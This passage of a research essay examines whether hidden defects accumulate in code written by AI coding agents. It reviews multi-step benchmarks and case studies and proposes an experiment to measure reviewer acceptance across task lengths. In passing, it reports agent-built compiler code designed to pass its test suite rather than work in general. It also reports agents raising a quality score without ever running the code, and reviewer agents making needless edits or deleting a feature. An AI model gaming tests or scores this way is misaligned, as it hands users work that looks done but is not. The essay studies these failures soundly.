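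AI seems to use more tokens when working with messy code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) found an association between a code-quality score and the number of tokens AI reviewers used on 465 pull requests written by agents. The same study cites work by Borg and colleagues in which AI refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. This is some evidence that code quality also affects correctness, at least in refactoring.

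None of these experiments had maintainers decide whether to accept the code, so the link between erosion and rejection is untested. Poor code quality was a common reason for rejection in METR's maintainer review, but a low erosion score may not be what maintainers want. The scikit-learn library, whose maintainers took part in that review, has an erosion score of 0.41, higher than the 0.21 that GPT 5.5 averaged with the anti-slop prompt.

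### Building on human code or agent code

Another approach is to set style aside and test whether agents do worse when they build on code written by an agent instead of a person. Patel, Hou and colleagues did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (June 2026), using tasks from four existing benchmarks. They deleted the bodies of the functions involved in each task and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the project's existing tests and didn't already solve the original task. The same agent then attempted that task twice, once starting from its own rewrite and once from the human code.

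The agents usually did worse on the agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, where its success rate fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. There were four exceptions among the 16 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Model | Benchmark | Success on human code | Success on agent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-Bench Multilingual | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 39.0% | 39.8% |
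| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | FeatBench | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | FeatBench | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Most of these exceptions mean little by themselves. FeatBench, a set of requests for new features, contributed only 16 tasks to the comparison, and Claude's gain there is a single task. The rates for all 406 shared tasks are more informative. They imply drops of 9.6 points for GLM 4.7, 6.2 each for Claude and MiniMax, and zero for GPT-5, for an average of about 5.5.

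Patel and colleagues also looked for features of the agent code that predicted failure. The complexity and length of the first piece of code did not predict it. The clearest predictor in that code was a change in how it checked its input or handled errors, such as silently returning a default value where the human version would have raised an error. When the agent code had such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. These changes are hidden defects in the strict sense, because the code passed its tests and the fault caused trouble only when someone built on it.

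However, the developers wrote the second task's tests for a program containing the human code. If an agent's version raises a different but equally sensible type of error, those tests may fail even though a reviewer would not have objected. Patel and colleagues also had an AI judge trace the failures, and it linked the failing test to the changed behavior in only about a fifth of cases. Each agent had only one attempt on each version, so many of the differences on individual tasks are due to chance. Agent code led to the better result in 36% of the tasks where the two versions had different outcomes.

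### Broken features that agents inherit

Pan, Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to three steps in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026). They took 100 sequences of three related changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of their own. The study covered five coding systems, each with two models.

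Working from their own code lowered the agents' success on the new task by 5.6 points on average (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. At the first step, where both versions started from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so running everything twice doesn't explain the loss.

In one case, an agent's first change split the lines of its input incorrectly and failed the hidden tests. At the next step the agent reused the faulty logic and failed again, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code. Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed tests from an earlier step, and the agents almost never fixed these failures. In 28% of those cases, the agent had produced no valid change at the preceding step, so there was no faulty code to inherit.

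The disadvantage disappeared where the agents' earlier code passed all its tests. Pan and colleagues also excluded tasks that the earlier code had already solved, which left 619 cases. In these, agents completed the new task without breaking anything 2.7 percentage points more often on their own code than on the developers', with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. This result is the more relevant one for the accumulation model, because q(t) also counts only solutions that pass. It suggests that the damage from earlier steps mostly consists of failures that a thorough test suite would catch, which reduce S(t) without affecting q(t).

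Whether such a failure lowers S(t) or q(t) therefore depends on what the final tests cover. The published averages imply that agents working from their own code passed the new task's tests 40% of the time, but passed both those and all the earlier tests only 19.6% of the time. A benchmark that tested only the latest request would have counted the 40% as successes, even though about half of them left an earlier feature broken. When agents started from the developers' code, about a quarter of such successes did. If the tests for long tasks cover only part of the work, inherited failures like these become hidden defects and q(t) falls.

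The results of Patel and colleagues and of Pan and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Both studied agent code that had passed its tests. Patel and colleagues found an average drop of 5.5 points, while Pan and colleagues found no clear disadvantage, though their interval for the new task alone still includes a drop of up to 4 points. Pan and colleagues' tasks were also small (a typical human solution changed 17 lines), and more than a quarter of the later tasks had no functional connection to the earlier ones. Patel and colleagues made agents rewrite the functions that the next task involved, so a small difference in behavior was more likely to matter.

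### Longer chains of work

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, has the longest sequences. It contains 98 milestones from seven open-source projects, with 9 to 23 per project. A milestone is a group of related commits that averages 570 lines of code, far more than a step in the study by Pan and colleagues. The agent either works through a project's milestones on its own growing codebase (the continuous setting) or attempts each milestone on the developers' code (the isolated setting).

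Scores fell from over 80% in the isolated setting to at most 38% in the continuous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on scikit-learn fell from 93% to 21%. Each score is an average over all milestones that combines the share of required features the agent completed with a penalty for breaking existing ones, so the 80% and 38% are not pass rates and do not show a decline from the first milestone to the last. No agent completed more than about 13% of milestones without a failing test.

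The penalty makes the score drop quickly. An average milestone has 17 tests for new features and 6,218 for existing ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 50 existing ones, less than 1% of them, scores only about 42%. One early bug can also cause test failures at many later milestones until the agent fixes it. So a drop from 80% to 38% doesn't mean agents delivered half as many features.

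Deng and colleagues examined the two parts of the score separately. As a project went on, agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate, but their score for preserving old features levelled off as failures accumulated. This is good evidence that errors compound over long stretches of work. But tests detect these errors, so the errors shorten the test horizon.

### Whether later steps are harder in themselves

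SlopCodeBench never starts agents at a late checkpoint with a good solution to the earlier ones, so its falling pass rates could partly reflect harder requirements. In the code-search problem, matching code by its structure at the third checkpoint is clearly harder than adding two languages at the second. The benchmark also lowers later pass rates by giving an agent that crashes partway through a problem zero for all remaining checkpoints.

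The isolated runs in SWE-Milestone control for task difficulty, and so do Pan and colleagues' runs from the developers' code. In the latter study, agents working from their own code solved 35% of the second tasks and 45% of the third, but the third tasks were easier. The same agents solved 39% and 52% when they started from the developers' code. Building on their own work therefore lowered their success rate by 4.0 percentage points on the second tasks and 7.2 on the third, so the harm grew even though the raw success rate rose.

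This growth is consistent with defects building up, but it is slower than a constant defect rate would produce. When an agent built on one earlier change of its own, it did 90% as well as it did on the developers' code. If a second change had done the same proportional damage, the figure would have fallen to 81%, but it fell only to 86%. Two steps are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

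### Steps as a measure of task length

The accumulation model describes how acceptance changes per hour of human work, but these benchmarks count steps, and a step can be a 17-line fix or a 570-line milestone. SlopCodeBench's results are even harder to relate to hours because it converts checkpoints into fractions of each problem, so the last of three checkpoints counts as the same stage as the last of eight.

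Forecasts depend heavily on how many hours a checkpoint takes a skilled person. Suppose acceptance falls by 10% with each checkpoint. If a checkpoint takes one hour, the defect half-life is 6.6 hours, and an AI with a 40-hour test horizon and β = 1 has a review horizon of about 5 hours. If a checkpoint takes four hours, the half-life is 26 hours and the same AI's review horizon is almost 15 hours.

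Even with human timings, eight one-hour checkpoints wouldn't be the same as one eight-hour task. SlopCodeBench reveals the requirements one at a time, so the agent has to choose a design without knowing what it will need later. The tasks behind METR's time horizons usually state the goal at the start. SlopCodeBench agents also lose their memory of the conversation between checkpoints, whereas an agent in the middle of a long task may still remember why it wrote something. Both features probably make the code decay faster than it would in a single task of the same length. They also make the benchmark more like ordinary maintenance, where requests arrive unexpectedly and the person who wrote the code often no longer works on it.

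### Whether newer models decay less

Newer OpenAI models wrote better-structured code. Average erosion on SlopCodeBench fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5. It rose slightly for Anthropic's models, from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7. These are average levels, so they don't show whether newer models' code decays more slowly.

The problem appears to persist in the later study by Chapados and colleagues. When the models received no messages about quality, erosion reached roughly 0.8 in GPT-6 Luna's code at the last checkpoint and about 0.4 in Claude Haiku 5.5's. With simple reminders, Haiku's erosion was near zero, which suggests that some newer models can write well-structured code but don't do so unless prompted.

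Agents have improved more at keeping old features working. In SWE-Milestone's continuous setting, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36%, up from 26% for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT 5.3-Codex scored 29%, up from 13% for GPT 5.2-Codex. By METR's and Zhao's estimates, the test horizon roughly doubled between the two Claude models. Erosion on SlopCodeBench rose from 0.70 to 0.75 between the same two models.

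## Checking whether review and repair stop the build-up

The main objection to the accumulation model is that developers on real projects correct code as they go. SlopCodeBench's agents extend their own code with nobody fixing it between steps, and METR's maintainers judged a single attempt. If reviewers catch hidden defects about as fast as agents introduce them, defects may accumulate in benchmarks but not in real software development.

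### Adding review to the model

Suppose someone reviews the work as it proceeds, catches a fraction *r* of the hidden defects, and has each of those repaired. Defects still arise at a rate of λ per human-hour, but they survive at a rate of only λ(1 − r). A careful final reviewer would then accept

q(t) = e^(−λ(1 − r)t)

If review catches three quarters of the defects, a quarter remain, and the defect half-life rises from four hours to 16. On 40-hour tasks, the share of passing solutions that are accepted then rises from about one in a thousand to 18%. The table shows the effect on the review horizon, assuming β = 1 and a half-life of four hours before review.

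| Test horizon | No review during the work | Review catches 75% | Review catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.5 hours | 4.9 hours | 6.3 hours |
| 40 hours | 3.5 hours | 11 hours | 18 hours |
| 160 hours | 3.9 hours | 14 hours | 30 hours |
| No limit | 4 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours |

Review makes a large difference, but doubling the length of a task still squares the acceptance rate, and the review horizon still has a ceiling. An AI with a 160-hour test horizon and 75% review has the same 11-fold gap as an AI with a 40-hour test horizon and no review. That level of review therefore delays the gap by two doublings of the test horizon, or about seven months at the pace Faisal reports.

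To stop the gap from growing, review would have to keep improving. If λ stays the same, the share of defects that review misses has to halve each time the test horizon doubles, for example from 20% at 40 hours to 10% at 80 and 5% at 160. Extra rounds of review help only if they catch defects that earlier rounds missed. Two independent rounds that each catch 75% of defects would raise the half-life from four hours to 64. But if one defect in five escapes every round, the half-life can't rise above 20 hours, however many rounds there are.

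Under a fixed discount, review and repair help equally at every task length. If reviewers accept 58% of passing solutions and repairs make three quarters of the rest acceptable, acceptance rises to about 90%. With β = 1, the review horizon rises from 16% of the test horizon to 79%, whether the test horizon is an hour or a month.

Review time also grows in proportion to the length of the work. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to read what would have taken an hour to write, and half an hour to repair each defect found. At 75% review, a 40-hour task then takes about nine hours of human attention and a 160-hour task about 37. The AI saves more than three quarters of the labor in both cases, but nobody can hand over a month of work and come back only at the end. Only an AI reviewer could remove that human work, so it matters a lot how well AI reviewers catch hidden defects.

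### What AI reviewers catch

Controlled tests of review have mostly used AI reviewers and automatic checkers instead of people. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked when a nominally weaker model can reliably judge a stronger agent's patch. When they gave reviewers structured evidence that nobody had checked, the reviewers caught more faulty patches but also rejected more good ones. With evidence from the official tests and a format chosen for each reviewer, five of six reviewers improved on both measures over 122 new cases, and two made no mistakes. Larger reviewers weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

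That suggests an *r* close to 1 only for faults that the official tests can detect. Those tests don't exist in ordinary work, so Guo and colleagues also tried static analysis and AI-written tests. Most of the wrongful rejections came from cases that these checks couldn't settle. Hidden defects are unsettled by definition, since they have already passed the tests.

Reviewers can also damage correct code. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs for each model. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 made needless edits in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When an external checker reported that nothing was wrong, all three models left the code unchanged in every run.

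Each needless edit is another chance to introduce a defect. If reviewing each hour's work adds a hidden defect 2% of the time, the 16-hour half-life in the example falls to 11 hours. The checker avoided this problem, but it can only report violations of written rules.

Feedback aimed at a quality score has a similar weakness. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) gave agents a code-health rating tool that they could consult repeatedly while reorganizing code. In one session, the first edit lowered the score from 8.95 to 7.83, and a second raised it to 9.24. Only one of the sessions whose logs the study describes included an attempt to run the reorganized program. In the others, the agent never compiled or ran the code, so it could not know whether the code still worked.

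Even so, repeated feedback seems to affect structure more than instructions given once, as the SlopCodeBench experiments suggest. Chapados and colleagues sent agents reports that named specific functions, and the agents reworked most of them. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared two ways of organizing an application over a long run of changes. Prompt wording altered only one of the designs, but an AI reviewer that considered how well the parts belonged together altered both.

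It is less clear that feedback makes the code more correct. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) had agents revise their own patches on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Before each new attempt, an agent received nothing, its previous patch, or that patch with a list of the tests it still failed. Claude Haiku solved 44% to 49% of tasks depending on the feedback, and Claude Sonnet solved 85% to 89%. The study was too small to rule out an effect of feedback, and its scorer initially rejected 23 of 50 patches known to be correct.

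*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) comes closest to testing the objection. It gives agents the same later request on top of human code, agent code that has passed hidden tests, and agent code that nobody has checked. It then adds repair and follows agents through 20 requests in a row. This separates the difficulty of extending agent code from the effect of an earlier mistake. Benchmarks that carry failed work forward mix the two. The study concludes that agents can't be left to work alone. One reason it gives for doubting self-review is that an agent's tests can contain the same errors as its code. But the study's outside check is also a set of tests, so its results concern the repair of visible failures more than *r* for hidden defects.

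### Splitting a long project into parts

Another reason to doubt the accumulation model is that a long project may consist of many shorter tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts that keep affecting one another. A month-long project is easier to split, and one that takes years nearly always has milestones and a team. Cotra describes many large software projects as collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

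If an extreme version of this is true, AIs that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Manager AIs would divide up the work and other AIs would do the parts, with records good enough that no single agent would need to understand the whole project.

In the accumulation model, splitting a project into parts does not by itself change its chance of being free of serious defects. With a four-hour half-life, that chance is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, for a 40-hour project, whether or not it is divided into ten four-hour parts. The gain comes from checking each part before starting the next. If a perfect reviewer rejects half of the passing parts and an agent redoes them, the project needs about 20 passing attempts at four-hour tasks, compared with about a thousand passing attempts at the whole project without those checks. If the reviewer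 misses a quarter of the defects, the finished project has an 18% chance of being clean, the same result as the formula with review.

Cotra's argument therefore depends on how good the checks are and on how many defects come from conflicts between parts rather than faults within them. Ten parts have 45 pairs that might conflict and 20 parts have 190, so if every pair carried the same risk, the number of these defects would grow faster than the project. In practice, well-designed programs are built so that most pairs of parts never interact.

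Cotra thinks the extreme version "probably won't fully work". People on a project benefit from understanding the bigger picture in ways that task lists don't capture, and dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and persistent enough to do far more documentation and task tracking than human teams do, so Cotra expects the approach to work surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of projects. The article's examples of what agents could already produce from very precise specifications are a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months.

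### Inside the compiler and the browser

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one at Anthropic in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines, can build the Linux kernel, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

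Toward the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks to block such changes. One agent's job was to merge duplicate code, and another's was to criticize the design and improve the structure. This continuous review and repair, though done by AIs, probably got the project much further than an unsupervised agent would have gone. But when Carlini later tried to fix the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes still frequently broke existing features.

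The agents could split the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing, but compiling Linux was one large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the new compiler for the rest, so a failure could be traced to a few files. Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Few projects have a finished, trusted version of the same product to check against.

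Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, examined the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner found a coherent architecture, impressive design documents and the quality of a competent textbook implementation. But several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general, a hidden kind of defect that more passing tests don't reveal. Lattner expected the compiler to work poorly beyond its test suite, and the project's bug reports appeared to confirm this.

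For the browser, the company Cursor ran a much larger group of agents for a week without intervening. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, a single typo could hold up the whole system, so Cursor let small errors through for other agents to fix. The error rate stayed "small and constant", which is direct evidence that agents can repair some kinds of mistake as fast as they make them.

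Most of the errors Lin describes, such as typos and mismatched interfaces, show up as soon as someone compiles the code. Structural faults lasted longer. An early version of the browser had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. In a later run with better instructions, agents reorganized the code into many self-contained packages. The project was badly broken for a few days and then recovered, so agents can undo a structural mistake at this scale, at least when they have the right goal.

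Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave more than three million lines of the browser's code a maintainability score of 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4. It sells the tool that produced the score, and Cursor never presented the browser as a finished product. The score also comes from a single snapshot, so it can't show whether problems built up over the week or the code was equally poor from the first day.

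OpenAI has a longer record of agents maintaining a product in use. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes five months in which agents wrote all of an internal product, about a million lines, directed by three engineers and later seven. The agents copied patterns already in the code, including poor ones, and the design drifted. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up but couldn't keep up. They then wrote down rules for the code and had agents regularly look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

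Lopopolo estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. The fifth of the engineers' week spent on cleanup is then only about 2% of the hand-written time, so the cleanup took little time relative to the amount of code, though it used scarce human hours. Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that repair can stop the build-up. But it is an insider's account without measurements of the code, and Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

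### Reverts and later edits

A more general test is to see what happens to AI code after projects merge it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when about 90% were labelled as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

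These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They are weaker evidence on whether human review prevented one, because people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests.

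In the model, this would lower *r* just as the amount of AI code was growing. If people catch 75% of hidden defects in the changes they review, and automated reviewers catch none that people would miss, review lengthens a four-hour half-life to 12 hours at the 89% rate but only to about 8 hours at 68%. Good automated reviewers could make up the difference, but the company's data can't show whether they did.

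AI code may need more human attention than other code. He et al. found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than the same developers' other work of similar size, though they didn't go through more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds. In open-source projects, AI code may not get reviewed at all. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* examined 600 rejected AI pull requests by hand and found that 38% had received no meaningful human response.

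*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five agents with human developers, using public pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The study checked whether each merged change was reverted within 90 days.

| Author | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Human developers | 52 | 11.5% |
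| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates clearly different from people's, in opposite directions. Claude Code's pull requests were almost ten times as large as human ones but were reverted about as often. If each changed line carried a fixed risk of a revert, Claude Code's revert rate would have been nearly 70%. This is some evidence against a steep build-up of serious, noticeable faults. However, there were only 267 Claude Code pull requests, and a team may prefer to patch a large change instead of reverting it.

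Kraishan also counted later commits per changed line. Claude Code's work had the fewest, with a median of 0.5 per 100 lines compared with 5.3 for people. Most of this difference comes from the size of the pull requests. The study counted later commits only to the most-changed file in each pull request but divided by the lines changed in all its files, so large pull requests look stable almost automatically. Without the division, Claude Code and human developers had nearly the same number of later commits.

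Reverts reveal faults that someone notices soon and can trace to one change. People usually notice slow decay late and can't trace it to a single change. If a hidden defect takes an average of a year to cause trouble, only 22% of these defects will surface within 90 days and 4% within two weeks. A design that makes every later feature take 10% longer may never give anyone a reason to undo the original change. Reverts can also miss plain errors. *Merged, Not Measured* reran 30 merged performance fixes written by AI, and 14 of them changed the program's behavior on inputs that no test covered.

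Later edits are hard to interpret because developers often edit useful code and may avoid code that is too tangled to touch. *Who Finishes the Job?* counted later fixes and found that AI code had higher odds of getting one. Kraishan's count looks more favorable to agents, perhaps because it includes new features as well as repairs.

The effort needed to make the next change is a more direct measure of slow decay, but the evidence is mixed. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues in which developers who extended code written with AI help had no more trouble maintaining it than those who extended code written without it. They also cite an earlier study of open-source projects that linked adopting Cursor's coding tool to faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term. The AI-assisted code in Borg's experiment was written by people working alongside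 the AI, so the result is a better guide to supervised coding than to a week of work by an agent alone.

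## Designing an experiment that separates the two models

Nobody appears to have measured q(t) for one AI on the same work at several lengths. That would require long projects, maintainers willing to read a lot of code, and human work for comparison at every length. The seven-step protocol below is followed by sample sizes, costs and ways the results could be misleading.

### Step 1: cut the same project into tasks of several lengths

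In most benchmarks, the long tasks also involve a different kind of work from the short ones. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) found lower scores on longer coding tasks but warns that content changes along with length, so the result is "diagnostic rather than causal". The size of the decline can depend heavily on content. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten models attempted 396 tasks, and average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest group to 52.0% on the longest. A score that gives partial credit fell by 0.46 for software engineering but only 0.03 for structured data extraction.

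An experiment can avoid this problem by dividing a project that needs about 40 hours of human time into one-hour stages. A one-hour task is a single stage, and the AI starts from the human code for everything before it. A four-hour task is four consecutive stages, which the AI receives as one specification. The 16-hour task and the whole project work the same way. The short tasks should come from the beginning, middle and end of the project, so that they contain the same mix of work as the long one. Zhao also concludes that only testing the same task at several lengths can settle whether failure becomes more likely as work proceeds.

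Deng and colleagues' SWE-Milestone pipeline already does part of this. It groups a project's commits into milestones, works out which depend on which, and rebuilds the code at each one to check that the tests run. It doesn't measure how long the work takes people, so the experimenters would have to time developers on the stages. The projects should also be private or newer than the AI's training data, or the AI may have memorized the human solution.

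A project can take more hours without its parts depending more on each other. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hundred independent renames with a database change that requires updating the storage code, then the programming interface, then the client. A hidden defect can spread only in the second kind of project. The paper recommends reporting both the number of stages and the length of the longest chain of dependent stages. For this experiment, projects that take more hours must also have longer chains.

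A few published experiments have varied the length of one task, though none used maintainers. In the cleanest, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word and added its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and only the number of turns changed. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of getting through without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

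Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. Even with no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Adding errors lowered accuracy further, so earlier mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Results from one type of model may therefore not hold for another.

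As another control, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) repeats the same task with the same number of steps but a shortened conversation history, which separates the effect of more steps from the effect of more text. The coding experiment should include some 16-hour runs in which the conversation is cleared after each stage. If reviewers accept more of the work from those runs, the long conversation was causing some of the defects.

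Both studies used tasks with exactly checkable answers, so no defect could go undetected. They provide evidence about S(t), and the experiment can follow their design.

### Step 2: grade every solution by tests and by blinded reviewers

The tests give S(t), and reviewers' verdicts on the passing solutions give q(t). Reviewers should also read a random sample of failing solutions, as METR's maintainers did, in case some good solutions fail the tests. The AI should receive the same written standards as a new contractor, including any rules on tests and documentation. Otherwise some solutions will be rejected for breaking rules the AI was never given.

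Reviewers shouldn't know who wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 participants (37.5%) changed their criteria when a label attributed code to a language model. Those who trusted AI more looked harder for problems of quality and consistency, and those who trusted it less looked for logical errors. A label would therefore affect which defects lead to a rejection. Obvious traces in the code can also reveal its author, so the experimenters should remove any label, delete leftover debugging files, and standardize the formatting.

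Reviewers often disagree about the same patch. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, had three raters judge 52 test-passing patches for five bugs at Google. When each rater wrote their own list of requirements, their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three new raters with a shared list reached 0.66. Maintainers should therefore agree on the requirements for each project before anyone sees a solution, and apply them at every task length.

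A list written in advance can't cover every bad design, so reviewers should also say whether they would merge the work and list each defect that would block it on its own. With a four-hour defect half-life, the average number of such defects is 0.17 in a one-hour solution, 0.7 at four hours, 2.8 at 16 and 6.9 at 40. Under a fixed discount, the average stays roughly constant. These counts remain informative on long tasks where reviewers reject almost everything.

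### Step 3: have the same reviewers judge human work

Maintainers may reject large changes more often, whoever wrote them, because there is more to object to. Suppose reviewers accept 68% of one-hour human changes and 34% of 40-hour ones, while an AI's acceptance rate falls from 50% to 25%. The AI's rate is 74% of the human rate at both lengths, so the drop isn't specific to the AI.

Each project already has one human version, the code that its maintainers merged. A paid developer can write a second, which also provides the human times for step 1. A maintainer from outside the review panel must merge this second version before it counts toward the human baseline. The developer's first draft is also worth keeping, because it is a fairer comparison for an AI that gets one attempt.

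### Step 4: set the same next task on human code and agent code

The next step is to stop some projects after 4, 16 and 39 hours and set the same one-hour task twice, once on the human's code and once on the agent's. If hidden defects build up, the disadvantage of working from the agent's code should be larger at later stopping points.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects. In one setting, the agent began work on each bug with the developers' correct fixes for all the earlier ones already in the code. In the other, the code contained the agent's own earlier fixes instead. The table shows the share of bugs solved at each position in the 97 chains of three.

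| Model and starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, correct code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, its own code | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correct code | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, its own code | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |

With correct starting code, the later bugs were slightly easier than the earlier ones, so harder tasks can't explain the decline. The two settings, which most benchmarks don't compare, also gave almost the same result on the first bug, where the starting code was the same.

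But the agents also inherited their failures. GPT-5.5 failed to fix 37.5% of the first bugs, and it started the second bug with those still in the code. A test had already caught each of these failures, so they affect S(t), and the table gives little evidence about hidden defects. The experiment should therefore analyze runs that start from passing code separately from runs that start from failing code. In their June 2026 comparison of human and agent code, Patel and colleagues required the agent's first step to pass the existing tests.

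The tests for the next task must also be fair to both versions. When Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to a single shared file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. In one chain, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the issue named. A later test failed even though the agent had changed the right file correctly. The agent may have left out necessary work, or the test may depend on preparation that nobody asked for. Tests reduce this problem if they check only what a user of the program would see.

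A smaller group of runs can test directly whether hidden defects make later tasks harder, by adapting the error injection that Sinha and colleagues used. The experimenters plant one hidden defect in the human code and set the next task as before. If success falls, the defect caused the fall. If it doesn't, that type of defect may matter to reviewers without making later work harder.

### Step 5: add requirements that the agent didn't expect

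An agent that knows every future requirement can design for them, but real developers rarely know them all. After the 40-hour version is complete, the experimenters should therefore add three or four requirements that neither the agent nor the human developer knew about, much as SlopCodeBench does.

Orlanski and colleagues had no human version of the same programs to compare with the agents' rising costs. They argue that replacing the agent's code with a reference solution between steps would stop its early decisions from causing problems later. That is a good reason to let the agent keep building on its own code in some runs. A second set of runs that start from human code would then show how much of the extra cost comes from the program being larger.

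The useful measures are the tokens an agent needs to implement each new requirement and, on a few projects, the hours a person needs. If the code decays, both should grow faster on the agent's version. These measures reveal bad designs that a reviewer might approve because the finished code looks tidy.

### Step 6: record time to fix as well as accept or reject

The time needed to fix a rejected solution shows how serious the rejection is. METR says it would be interesting for a future study to compare the time to a finished patch for AI agents and humans. In this experiment, developers would repair a random sample of rejected solutions until the original reviewer accepted them, because the hours they spend are better evidence than a reviewer's guess.

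The sample has to be random at each length. If developers choose what to repair, they will probably avoid the worst cases, and long solutions will look easier to fix than they are.

### Step 7: repeat with several generations of AI

Forecasting also requires the trend in the defect rate, so the experiment should test at least three generations of AI models on the same projects. Reviewers should see code from all the models mixed together, during the same months. METR points out that standards in open-source projects may shift as agents write more of the code. If reviewers instead assessed each model's code when that model was released, they would confuse this shift with a change in the models.

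Older AIs will rarely pass the longest versions. With β = 1, an AI with an eight-hour test horizon passes one in six 40-hour tasks, so it needs about 24 attempts to produce four passing solutions. For such an AI, replacing the 40-hour version with a 15-minute one takes fewer attempts.

### How many solutions the experiment needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the acceptance rates at two lengths, and p̄ their average. The number of passing solutions needed at each length is

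n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size (80% power). The formula assumes the reviews are independent. In the last column of the table, reviewers accept only 68% of defect-free work, so both acceptance rates are 68% of q.

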